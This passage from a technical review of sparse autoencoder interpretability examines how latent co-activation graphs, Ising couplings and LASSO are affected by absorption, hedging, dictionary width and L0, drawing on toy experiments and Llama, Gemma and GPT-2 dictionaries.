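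The couplings formed the clearest blocks, with one block of latents per shape, when k was roughly 8 to 16. At lower values, single latents represented several shapes and the blocks were faint. At higher values, each shape had so many redundant latents that its block broke into fragments. For all eight shape types, the latents in the recovered group were enough to reconstruct the corresponding shape.

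However, the researchers chose the four shapes uniformly at random, so no shape tended to accompany any other. The test shows that couplings can find the latents that jointly represent one shape, but not that they can distinguish those latents from latents for two separate concepts that often occur together. Adjustment is supposed to make that distinction.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes an experiment closer to that problem. Its synthetic data had 128 features, half line segments and half curved shapes, with four active in each sample. The researchers grouped an SAE's latents by partial correlation and by another method based on firing statistics. Recovery was decent when the features were independent but less accurate when they were correlated, because co-firing can merge separate concepts. Ising couplings differ from partial correlations but depend on the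 same co-firing, so the Ising model probably shares some of this weakness.

### Five measures on three concepts

Bhalla and colleagues compared Ising couplings with four simpler measures at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that varied a hexadecimal colour code, a day of the week or a temperature in Fahrenheit. For each of these three concepts, they used the known labels to select the three latents that best represented it. They then checked which measures gave high scores to pairs of latents within a group and low scores to pairs from different groups.

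| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ising coupling | Firing, adjusted for the other latents | Among the two clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | Chance that one latent fires when the other does | Among the two clearest |
| PMI | Joint firing relative to chance | Less clear than the best two |
| Pearson correlation | Activation strengths | Groups not recovered |
| Decoder cosine similarity | Angle between decoder directions | Groups not recovered |

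Cosine similarity can fail to identify related latents because latents that together span the space a concept occupies can have almost perpendicular directions. Latents for neighbouring parts of a curved range may also point in different directions. Whether two latents belong together therefore depends on when they fire, which may not be clear from the angle between them.

The comparison covers only nine latents, which form 36 pairs, nine of them within a group. The researchers judged the results by looking for blocks in the matrices. Colours, weekdays and temperatures are also quite distinct subjects, so the test contains few of the plausible but false links that would appear in a corpus.

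Conditional co-activation is the ordinary conditional probability for a pair of latents and, despite its name, does not adjust for other latents. It did about as well as the Ising model, which does adjust for them. The comparison therefore supports using firing patterns over decoder angles, but gives little reason to prefer adjusted scores to unadjusted ones.

Xu grouped attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between tokens, using either Ising couplings or mutual information, a simpler, unadjusted measure. In two models, the groups based on mutual information agreed about twice as well with known types of head. This may be because Xu set each head's threshold so that it counted as active on exactly half the examples, which left no always-on heads for the Ising model's fields to account for. SAE latents are much sparser, and Xu makes no claim about them.

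### Groups found without labels

Bhalla and colleagues also ran the Ising method on a full dictionary of 32,768 latents, trained on the same layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 64 latents active per token. Without labels, the method recovered separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one they had not looked for, which tracked uncertainty in scientific writing, such as the degree of measurement error or imprecision.

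These examples show that the method is useful for suggesting hypotheses, but they don't show how often a group picked at random from its output would be meaningful. The researchers call this kind of recovery possible but unreliable. One difficulty is that many latents respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the co-activation pattern. Another is that the trained dictionaries spread each concept over many overlapping, partly redundant latents, with both positive and negative couplings inside one group. The researchers expect clean communities when a concept's latents all fire together or all exclude each other, but not in this mixed case, which they found in Llama.

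Their employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, has since moved towards different tools. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* calls grouping SAE latents after training a clear success but probably not the most efficient approach. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun train a network whose basic units are spaces of several dimensions, so that related directions are grouped from the start.

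### Nodewise LASSO graphs

LASSO is linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets the weaker ones to exactly zero. To build a graph, researchers run one regression per latent. For latent i they choose coefficients β that minimise

‖f_i − Σ β_ij f_j‖² + λ Σ |β_ij|,

where f_i is the list of latent i's strengths across the sample, the sums run over the other latents and λ sets the penalty. Each nonzero β_ij is a candidate link. *Prior-informed conditional Gaussian graphical models* (2026), which applies the technique to proteins, explains why this works for Gaussian data: β_ij equals −Ω_ij / Ω_ii, so the zeros in the regressions match the zeros in the precision matrix.

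In the legal example, if firing is coded as 1 and silence as 0, an unpenalised regression of the citation latent on the date latent alone gives a slope of 0.36. When the legal-text latent is added as a second predictor, its coefficient is 0.83 and the date latent's coefficient falls to zero. Researchers have also used LASSO to trace circuits, the paths by which some latents influence others, but a co-activation graph describes only how latents vary together.

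*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, presented at ICML 2026, applies this approach to Gemma Scope, Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. The method first screens pairs by how their firing overlaps, because regressing every latent on all the others would take a lot of compute. It then runs the regressions and compares the resulting links with those from resampled null data. On FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and WMDP-bio, a set of biology texts related to hazardous knowledge, the graphs were sparse, modular and stable when the researchers resampled the data. Many neighbourhoods joined latents with related meanings. Neither decoder cosine similarity nor raw correlation explained the graphs well. Only some of the structure appeared in both datasets.

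A preliminary experiment of the same kind on Gemma 2 27B gives a sense of the numbers. It used a dictionary of about 131,000 latents at layer 10, with about 134 active per token on FineWeb. Screening kept each latent's strongest statistically significant correlations as candidates. After the regressions, a link survived only if each latent helped to predict the other. The researcher repeated everything on 30 random samples, each time with a matching null in which every latent's activations had been shuffled separately:

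| Found in at least | Links | Links expected from the null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 10 samples | 5,286 | 0 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

Nearly all the links that a single sample can produce are therefore noise. Requiring a link to appear in at least two samples reduces the estimated share of false links to about 3.5% and leaves an average of less than one link per latent. The 302 links that appeared in every sample involve only 227 latents, under 0.2% of the dictionary. Links between latents that fire often are more likely to recur, since a rare latent may hardly fire in some samples.

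That probably explains why the most stable groups were mostly about grammar. Separate groups of five to nine latents covered possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", the phrase "has been", negations, and "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb. Many of the smallest groups consisted of near-duplicate latents with similar decoder directions, which is evidence of redundancy in the dictionary rather than composition.

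The largest connected group, with 98 latents, was less coherent. One of its communities mixed apostrophes, numbers, dates and legal citations. Others combined technical jargon, legal language, code and proper names. These latents may share some broad property of formal text, but the regressions did not separate them into recognisable concepts.

### Missing causes and real correlations

Both methods can adjust only for latents in the data. If the dictionary had no legal-text latent, the citation and date latents would keep their full correlation of 0.50 and appear directly linked. If it had one that fired in only a random half of the 240 legal blocks, perhaps because of absorption or a high threshold, the partial correlation would fall to 0.36 instead of zero. Since no SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, some common causes may also lie in the reconstruction error.

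Resampling doesn't rule out links created by a missing common cause, because that cause affects every sample from the same corpus and the links can be stable across samples. The shuffled null can't separate direct from indirect associations either, because shuffling latents separately destroys both. A link that exceeds the null is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could still be indirect.

The correlation screen in the LASSO method can also remove directly linked pairs before the regression can find them. Two latents can be uncorrelated overall but linked once the regression includes a third, if the direct and indirect effects cancel. The resulting graph contains only a subset of the correlation graph's edges. Interpreting those edges as conditional dependence relies on rules for Gaussian data, which hold only approximately for SAE activations.

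Adjusting for other latents can also create links. Suppose the red and circle latents fire independently, and a third latent fires whenever at least one of them does. If the third latent is active and the red latent is silent, the circle latent must be active. Adjusting for the third latent therefore creates a negative link between red and circle. Near-duplicate latents can instead remove links. If the dictionary contains two copies of the red latent, each copy predicts the other so well that LASSO may drop the link from one of them to the circle latent. A missing link is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't combine the two concepts.

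Even a link that remains after ideal adjustment may come from the corpus. Legal citations usually include a year, so even among legal documents, a citation could make a date more likely. The citation and date latents would then have a direct statistical link even if the model never used them together. Xu found that changing the text can considerably change how attention heads are grouped. For the same model, the groups from artificial sequences and from natural text had agreement scores between 0 and 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Links that appear in very different corpora are more likely to reflect the model or the dictionary, but neither estimator can distinguish between those two sources.

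## Experiments where the true features are known

With synthetic data, researchers choose the true features and how often those features fire together. They can then compare each latent with the feature it should match, which is impossible in a language model. Most of these experiments use a handful of features with perpendicular directions, the easiest case for an SAE. Even then, SAEs often mishandle features that co-occur. Some errors make latents fire together when the features they mainly track are unrelated. Others stop two latents from ever firing together, even though one latent's feature never occurs without the other's.

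### Why a sparsity penalty favours merging

Suppose the red and circle features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active at strength 1. With one latent for each feature, the SAE reconstructs the vector perfectly and the strengths add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can also reconstruct the vector perfectly. The vector has length √2, so this latent needs a strength of about 1.41. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, so it is 29% lower with the combined latent. Training normally keeps every decoder direction at length 1, because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by pairing long directions with small strengths.

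The earlier L0 calculation showed the same incentive under a penalty on the number of active latents. In a TopK dictionary, the combined latent frees one of the k active slots for another latent.

A combined latent lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59 each time the two features fire together, so it matters most for pairs that often do. If each feature is active on 10% of tokens and both are active on 4%, adding the combined latent lowers the average L1 penalty from 0.200 to 0.177. If the features were independent, they would fire together on 1% of tokens, and the penalty would fall only to 0.194.

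In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) looked for this merging in data modelled on coloured shapes. Each input had one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the compressed vectors mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for colour-shape pairs. When colour and shape always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the original features. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairs even more consistently.

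Commenters objected that the equal-strength data contains no trace of the original axes. Every vector lies on a diagonal, so an SAE that learns the diagonals describes the data correctly. Anders agreed that the true features of this dataset were not the ones he had intended.

The objection is weaker when the strengths vary independently. The vectors then fill a square, which both the original axes and the diagonals can describe perfectly. If each strength is uniform between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1.00 for the original axes and 0.94 for the diagonals, so it favours the pairs. Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs contained just one feature, which makes the original axes visible. More SAEs found the true features with this data, but they did not do so reliably.

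### How absorption works

In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a team that included David Chanin, who also led the work on feature hedging, studied features that form a hierarchy. They used four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. Suppose one feature stands for "animal" and is active on 25% of inputs, another stands for "dog" and is active on 5%, and the other two are unrelated. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one change: dog could be active only when animal was, though still on 5% of inputs. The SAE now learned these latents:

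| Latent | Encoder responds to | Decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Animal without dog | Animal |
| Dog | Dog | Animal + dog |
| Third | Third feature | Third feature |
| Fourth | Fourth feature | Fourth feature |

When only the animal feature was present, the animal latent had a strength of 0.99. When the dog feature was also present, the animal latent was inactive and the dog latent had a strength of 1.42, close to √2.

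The encoder produces this gap by giving the animal latent a positive weight on the animal direction and a negative weight of about the same size on the dog direction. The latent's score is 1 when animal occurs alone and 1 − 1 = 0 when animal and dog occur together. In the second case the animal latent is inactive, and the dog latent's decoder supplies both directions. Dog never occurs without animal, so the dog latent never has to represent dog on its own. The average L1 penalty for the two features falls from 0.300 to 0.271, with no extra latent and no loss of accuracy. An SAE with exactly the right number of latents can therefore reach a lower loss by learning the wrong features.

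Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of animal varied slightly, the dog latent alone could no longer reproduce every mixture, because its decoder adds the two directions in a fixed ratio. The animal latent made up the difference with weak activations:

| Strength of animal | Strength of dog | Animal latent | Dog latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.37 |
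| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.37 |

This makes co-activation very sensitive to the firing threshold. In these examples, the animal latent's strength is roughly the animal feature's strength minus 0.8. The feature's strength had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two latents would fire together on about 98% of dog inputs with a threshold of zero and about 31% with a threshold of 0.25.

Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. The researchers also let dog occur without animal 5% of the time. With an L1 coefficient of 0.005, both latents fired when both features were present, though the animal latent had a strength of only 0.61. With a coefficient of 0.02, the animal latent did not fire on these inputs. When dog occurred alone, the dog latent had a strength of 0.70, so it wrongly added about half of the animal feature. These rare errors increased the loss by less than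 the lower L1 penalty on the other 95% of dog inputs reduced it. Two SAEs trained on the same features can therefore differ in whether a pair of latents co-activates.

### Combination latents for independent features

In *Broken Latents*, Chanin trained an SAE with eight latents on data with four independent features, each active on 20% of inputs. An ideal SAE would use four latents and leave the other four inactive, but the trained SAE left only two inactive. Two others were duplicates of each other, and one represented the combination of features 0 and 1, although each of those features also had its own latent.

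When features 0 and 1 were both present, only the combination latent fired. Their individual latents therefore never fired together, although the features co-occurred on 4% of inputs, the rate expected by chance. Nothing in the data distinguished this pair from the other five. The SAE had room for a combination latent, and the choice of pair probably depended on the random initialization. In a co-activation graph, features 0 and 1 would look mutually exclusive.

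### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

Hedging occurs when an SAE has too few latents, even without a sparsity penalty. To study it, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on two features. In the hierarchical case, the "dog" feature was present in 20% of inputs with the "animal" feature and never appeared without it.

If the latent pointed exactly along the animal direction, its squared error would be 1 on every dog input and 0 on other animal inputs, averaging 0.20. Adding a dog component 0.24 times the size of the animal component reduces the error on dog inputs to 0.55 and raises it to 0.05 on the others, which lowers the average to 0.153, the minimum possible. The trained SAE learned almost this mixture, with a dog component about a quarter the size of the animal component. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this mixing, because dog inputs are also animal inputs, so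 the latent already fires on them.

The effect depends on how the two features are related:

| Second feature active when the first is | Second feature active when the first is not | What the single latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| 20% | 0% | A positive part of the second |
| 20% | 10% | A positive part of the second, unless the L1 penalty was strong |
| 10% | 20% | A negative part of the second, whatever the penalty |

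With two latents, the SAE recovered both features in the last two cases. The correlation interfered with recovery only when one of the features had no latent. With one latent and independent features, the constant b in the decoder accounted for the second feature's average value, 0.2, so including that feature in the latent would not have helped.

*Broken Latents* describes a similar result for a parent feature with two children. The parent was active on 30% of inputs, and each child on 40% of those. A single latent merged all three features and did not represent a fourth, independent one. Absorption gives the parent latent's encoder a negative child component and leaves its decoder unchanged, while hedging adds part of the child feature to both.

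Chanin's experiment with 20 features and five latents shows that hedging can also create false co-activation. The features ranged from rare and strong to common and weak. A feature that the SAE does not represent adds its firing probability times its squared strength to the average error. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered the five with the largest products, as expected.

Chanin then made a weaker feature, say "animal", fire whenever either of two stronger features, say "dog" and "cat", did. Animal was too unimportant to get its own latent. The dog and cat latents each included part of animal and a negative part of the other stronger feature, which probably keeps the SAE from counting animal twice when both dog and cat are present. When animal was active without dog or cat, perhaps because the input was about a horse, the dog and cat latents both fired weakly. A graph with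 a threshold of zero would link these two latents, even though the dog and cat features are independent. Adjusting for other latents could not remove the link, because none of them represents animal.

The weak activations were visible in a histogram of the dog latent's activation strengths, which had separate peaks for inputs with dog and inputs with only animal. Chanin added a loss term that penalised activations below 70% of a latent's recent maximum, and the SAE then recovered all five features. The fix worked less well when the parent was the most important feature in the dataset, because the SAE learned clean latents for the children but none for the parent. The hierarchy therefore could not appear in a co-activation graph.

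### Allowing too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the strongest activations across a batch of inputs, so L0 can be a fraction. They used five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others.

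With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each took in part of the shared feature. When the correlation was −0.4, the mixed-in component was negative instead. Uncorrelated features did not mix.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a related result for a simplified SAE. Suppose latent i is active and feature j is present, but the SAE's limit on active latents keeps latent j inactive. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on such inputs by about 2ε times the product of the two features' strengths. On all other inputs, it raises the error by an amount proportional to ε², which is much smaller. So if some inputs have more active features than the SAE allows, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum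 of the loss.

The proof implies that features that co-occur should mix even if they are uncorrelated, but no such mixing appeared in the five-feature experiment. The proof assumes an SAE without constants, whereas the trained SAEs had them. A constant can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, as it did in the hedging experiment, so that other latents take in only the correlated part. This probably also explains why negative correlations produced negative mixing.

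In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an L0 of 5 distorted every latent. An L0 of 18 also mixed features but left many latents correct. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary made of the true features. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction error at a given L0 would therefore have rejected the correct dictionary.

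Raising L0 from 2 to 11 during training still left many latents wrong, but lowering it from 20 to 11 recovered the true features.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires a latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ. For example, the dog feature must lower the animal latent's activation without the animal latent subtracting dog from the reconstruction. A tied SAE uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, so absorption cannot occur.

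Tying also makes a merged "animal + dog" latent less useful. On an input with animal alone, that latent would have a score of 0.71 and would fire when it shouldn't. Subtracting a constant could bring the score to zero, but it would also halve the latent's strength on dog inputs, from 1.41 to 0.71, and spoil the reconstruction.

In the toy models, tied SAEs solved the original animal and dog problem. With eight latents for four independent features, they learned one latent per feature and left the other four inactive. They did the same when one feature was the parent of two others. They also recovered ten features represented in nine dimensions, including a parent and child, though with some reconstruction error.

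Tying the encoder and decoder weights did not prevent hedging. The five-latent SAE that mixed the animal feature into its dog and cat latents was tied, and the single-latent SAE merged the parent and child features whether or not it was tied. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so forcing them to match has no effect on it. A penalty on similar decoder directions would not have helped the five-latent SAE either, because its faulty latents were already perpendicular to one another.

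Tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B also had problems that resembled absorption, as the toy results predict if the model has more features than the SAE has latents. One commenter warned that without separate encoders, SAEs trained on real models are much less sparse. Another pointed out that Anthropic originally separated the encoder from the decoder because this helped distinguish similar features. The toy features are all nearly perpendicular, so these experiments could not have shown that benefit.

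Another approach is to require the first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages them to represent general concepts. Nabeshima (2024) reports in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that this removed the gaps caused by absorption in a toy model. But the first few latents act as a narrow SAE, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues adjusted the weight of the inner reconstruction loss to trade off absorption against hedging. For a parent feature with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. When the children were active on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked well for all three.

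### Features that data cannot separate

Some data does not reveal the true features, as with the colours and shapes of equal strength. The same problem arises for any two features that never occur apart, and a little algebra explains why. Suppose red and circle always occur together at equal strength. Every vector is then a multiple of d₁ + d₂, where d₁ is the red direction and d₂ the circle direction. Adding any vector u to d₁ and subtracting it from d₂ leaves every input unchanged, since

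(d₁ + u) + (d₂ − u) = d₁ + d₂.

Reconstruction error is therefore no lower for the true pair of directions than for the alternatives. Inputs with red alone would reveal its direction, but an SAE might still learn the combination if those inputs were rare.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions under which the true features can be recovered. They define ρ₂ as the largest share, across all pairs of features, of one feature's inputs on which the other is also active. Their theory requires ρ₂ to be much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of true features. It also requires each input to contain only a few features, active features to be reasonably strong on average, and feature directions to be nearly perpendicular.

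Under these conditions, the features are identifiable, meaning that any other set of directions that explains the data and meets the same conditions must either closely match the true ones or split them into finer parts. Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their training method recovers all the features if some further conditions hold, such as that there are enough latents and that the features occur with roughly similar frequency.

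One experiment tested the co-occurrence limit with 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per input and 2,048 latents. The limit is 1/√n, or 0.0625 for n = 256. If active features were chosen at random, a given feature would be active on only about 0.8% of the inputs where another given feature is active, so the limit is about eight times the chance level. The share of features recovered dropped sharply as ρ₂ approached the limit.

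The limit becomes stricter as the number of features grows. With a million features, no feature could share even 0.1% of its inputs with any other. But every dog is an animal, so ρ₂ is 1 in any model with separate features for dogs and animals. The guarantee therefore does not cover realistic hierarchies, because ordinary concepts easily exceed the limit.

SAEs can still recover features beyond the 1/√n limit. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five-feature experiment, a correlation of 0.4 means that 64% of one feature's inputs also contain another, which is above the limit of 1/√5, or about 45%. The SAE with the right L0 still recovered every feature. Tied SAEs also recovered parents and children, with a ρ₂ of 1. One method loses its guarantee at the 1/√n limit and failed there in one test, but other SAEs do not necessarily fail at the same point.

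### Effects on a co-activation graph

The toy models make it possible to compare the graph of the true features with the graph of the latents:

| Case | True features | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and dog, full absorption | Share 5% of inputs, phi 0.40 | Never fire together, phi −0.11 |
| Two independent features with a combination latent | Share 4% of inputs, phi 0 | Individual latents never fire together, phi −0.19 |
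| Dog and cat without an animal latent | Independent | Fire together weakly on other animals |
| One feature with duplicate latents | One feature, so no pair | Probably fire together almost every time |

A link between two latents can therefore come from a missing parent or from duplicates, with no composition involved. A missing link is at least as hard to interpret. Suppose the model builds "red circle" from separate features and red circles are common. A single latent for the combination may then fire in place of the separate red and circle latents, while red squares, which are rarer, may still activate separate latents for red and square. The graph could then link red to square but not to circle, even though red and circle occur together more often.

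Decoder directions can reveal some of these errors. In the absorption example, the dog latent's decoder direction is an equal mix of the animal and dog features, so its cosine similarity with the animal latent is about 0.71. Two latents that never fire together but have such similar directions are good candidates for absorption. Hedging can produce the opposite pattern, as in the tied five-latent SAE, where the dog and cat latents were perpendicular but fired together weakly. Decoder angles and activation strengths together are therefore more informative than co-firing alone.

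### From toy data to language models

Absorption and hedging also appear in SAEs trained on language models. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports absorption in every one tested. Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and training them further. If an old latent contains part of a feature that later gets its own latent, further training should remove that part from the old latent. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and compared this with movement along random directions. As a control, they trained a copy of each SAE without the new latents on the same tokens.

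For Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 showed some. In one example, a single latent added to a dictionary with 8,192 came to represent stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this new direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. Before the addition, this general latent had contained part of a more specific concept, as in the toy model.

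The evidence on L0 is less direct, because nobody knows how many true features are active in a language model. In the toy data, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for the same two models, this similarity rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also predicted known labels best at about that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most public SAEs, many of which have an L0 below 100, allow too few active latents. They caution that the similarity measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one. The GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries described earlier have about 65 active latents, but the right L0 for those models could be different.

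The size of these effects probably does not carry over to language models. In most of these experiments, the toy features are active on 5% to 40% of inputs, whereas in the GPT-2 small dictionary about one latent in 385 is active on a typical token. At that rate, two independent features would fire together so rarely that a combination latent for them would barely improve sparsity. Combination latents in language models are more likely for concepts that often occur together, such as the words of a fixed phrase.

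Real features may also vary widely in strength, and some may not correspond to single directions. Chanin could not get the method based on activation peaks to work well on language-model SAEs, and suspected that the peaks overlap in these SAEs. Without clear peaks, a weak activation could reflect part of a missing parent feature, a weaker instance of the latent's own concept, or the model's uncertainty about an ambiguous word.

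## How co-activation changes with dictionary width and sparsity

In the toy experiments, dictionaries that were too narrow or too sparse created some links between latents and removed others. Researchers can't compare a language model's latents with its true features, but they can train several dictionaries on the same activations and check whether the same links appear. Clarke and colleagues did the first study of this kind in 2024. In the project's funding proposal, *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Bloom compared SAEs to a microscope and co-activation to a possible scratch on the lens.

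Clarke and colleagues found fewer and smaller clusters in wider dictionaries, which they consider reassuring for anyone who interprets latents one at a time. However, much of this trend could appear even if latents in wider dictionaries were no more independent.

### From activations to clusters

The study used seven SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths doubling from 768 to 49,152 latents, and Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair of latents over about two million tokens, then deleted weak edges until no connected group had more than 200 latents. They treated each remaining group of two or more latents as a cluster and each latent without an edge as isolated. To look for a pattern in a cluster, they collected text that activated it and plotted how strongly its latents fired.

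With the firing threshold of 1.5 for GPT-2 small, the number of active latents per token rises with width and levels off at around 30. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes an earlier SAE for the same layer, with about 25,000 latents and an L0 of about 65. According to Bloom's page *Feature Splitting SAEs*, he trained the later SAEs with an identical method, so the threshold probably removes about half of all firings. It removes a larger share of co-firing pairs, because 65 active latents form 2,080 pairs and 30 form 435.

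Clarke and colleagues found that most latents were isolated. Many pairs fired together much less often than they would if they were independent, and some more often. As width increased, the average co-occurrence rate fell, pairs that fired together more than expected became less common, and clusters became smaller. The share of latents in clusters also fell, then levelled off. In Gemma 2 2B, clusters were also smaller in dictionaries with a lower L0.

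A cluster counts as active on a token if any of its latents fires. In Gemma dictionaries with different L0 values, the number of active clusters per token was close to the number of active latents. The cluster count would be far lower if many latents from the same cluster fired together, so most latents that fire on the same token belong to different clusters or to none.

Clarke (2024), in *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, reports that co-activation declines with dictionary width but remains above chance even in the widest dictionaries. He attributes the decline mainly to feature splitting.

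### Why the raw rate must fall

Suppose n latents fire on every token in a dictionary with m latents. Each token then has n(n − 1)/2 co-firing pairs, out of m(m − 1)/2 possible ones. Over N tokens, the average pair shares

N × n(n − 1) / (m(m − 1))

tokens. This is an identity that holds however the latents are related. With 30 active latents and 2.048 million tokens, it gives:

| Width | Possible pairs | Average shared tokens per pair |
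|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.29 million | 3,025 |
| 3,072 | 4.7 million | 189 |
| 12,288 | 75 million | 12 |
| 49,152 | 1,208 million | 0.74 |

A dictionary that is 64 times wider therefore has an average co-activation rate about 4,100 times lower. The narrow SAEs had fewer than 30 active latents per token, but even with only 20 at a width of 768, the average would still fall about 1,800-fold. So a falling raw rate is not evidence that latents become more independent.

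*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* points out that N examples produce at most Nk firings in a TopK dictionary, whatever its width. It compares how often latents fire in dictionaries of different widths, then repeats the comparison with k fixed at 128 so that L0 does not change along with width.

### Comparing the counts with chance

Clarke and colleagues also calculated how often each pair would fire together if the latents were independent. The ratio of observed to expected joint firings is a better measure of co-activation than the raw rate, because splitting a latent can leave the ratio unchanged.

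Take the earlier example, in which the shape latent fires on 10,000 of a million tokens, the circle latent on 2,000 and both on 1,500. Suppose a wider dictionary splits the shape latent into five equally common latents for different kinds of document, and circles are equally frequent in each. It might also split the circle latent in five in some unrelated way:

| Dictionary | Shared tokens per pair | Jaccard | Observed-to-expected ratio |
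|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1,500 | 0.143 | 75 |
| Shape latent split | 300 | 0.081 | 75 |
| Both latents split | 60 | 0.026 | 75 |

The dependence between shapes and circles is the same in all three dictionaries, but the raw count falls 25-fold and Jaccard more than fivefold.

Averaging over the whole dictionary hides this kind of dependence. If the number of active latents per token has mean L0 and variance V, the total number of co-firing pairs divided by the number expected under independence is

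(L0² − L0 + V) / (L0² − Σp²),

where p is each latent's firing rate. In a wide dictionary, Σp² is small unless some latents fire almost everywhere. With an L0 of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, the result is about 1.08. In a TopK dictionary with k = 30, V is zero and the result is about 0.97. Both are close to 1 however strongly particular latents depend on one another. To measure independence, researchers need the spread of the ratios across pairs.

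Clarke and colleagues plotted the distribution of observed counts beside the distribution of expected counts. The observed distribution was broader, which shows dependence. But two distributions can look alike even when the counts for individual pairs are far from their expected values, since one pair's excess can offset another's shortfall.

Their best evidence for growing independence is that pairs above the expected rate became less common in larger SAEs. The sample size complicates this comparison. At a width of 49,152, the average pair should share 0.74 tokens, but a real pair can share only a whole number of tokens, and the plots leave out every pair that shares none. It would take about 8.4 billion tokens to give the average pair in the widest dictionary as many joint firings as in the narrowest.

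### A cut-off that moves

The limit of 200 latents on the largest group is also a different share of the dictionary at each width, from 26% at 768 latents to 0.4% at 49,152. To meet this limit, Clarke and colleagues searched for a new Jaccard cut-off for each SAE, so their cluster sizes for different SAEs are not based on the same minimum edge strength.

This rule can make clusters shrink as the dictionary widens, even in a graph with random edges. With 768 latents, the largest cluster reaches 200 latents when each latent has about 1.2 edges on average. Standard random-graph formulas give an average cluster size of about six at that density, not counting isolated latents. With 49,152 latents, a cluster of 200 has many more places to form by chance, so one appears at only about 0.9 edges per latent. The average cluster then has about four latents, and the share of latents in clusters falls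 from roughly 69% to 59%. Real co-activation graphs have far more isolated latents than these random graphs, so the calculation shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

Using the same Jaccard cut-off for every SAE would introduce a different bias. If two independent latents each fire on a share p of tokens, their expected Jaccard score is about p/(2 − p). With 30 equally common latents active per token, this expected score is 0.02 at a width of 768 and 0.0003 at 49,152. A score of 0.05 would be 2.5 times the chance level in the narrow dictionary and about 160 times in the wide one.

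A fairer comparison would use the same observed-to-expected ratio at every width, require a minimum number of joint firings, and show the cluster sizes from shuffled data. Clarke and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their finding that clusters shrink therefore accurately describes what their method produces, but it is weak evidence about how independent the latents are.

### Changing L0 at a fixed width

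Pairs of latents fire together more often as L0 rises. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Google released dictionaries of about 16,000 latents with L0 values from 22 to 445. A token with 22 active latents has 231 co-firing pairs, and one with 445 has 98,790. Over a million tokens, the average pair fires together on about 1.7 tokens in the sparsest dictionary and 736 in the densest, so denser dictionaries have many more chances to form edges.

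A lower L0 can also change which latents represent a concept. Bhalla and colleagues call it "capture" when a fixed group of latents fires together across the range of a continuous quantity, such as temperature. They call it "tiling" when each latent covers one part of the range and the latents rarely fire together. If a dictionary moved from capture to tiling as L0 fell, its co-activation graph would lose a cluster even though the language model had not changed.

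An example from Clarke and colleagues suggests that L0 can affect which latents fire together. At an L0 of about 80, latents for phrases such as "some of" and "all of" fired together on intermediate quantities. A similar cluster at an L0 of 22 divided the phrases into more distinct categories. Both SAEs describe the same layer of the same model, so the difference must come from the SAEs. The example does not show which SAE is closer to how the model represents quantities.

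### Are compositions lost or replaced?

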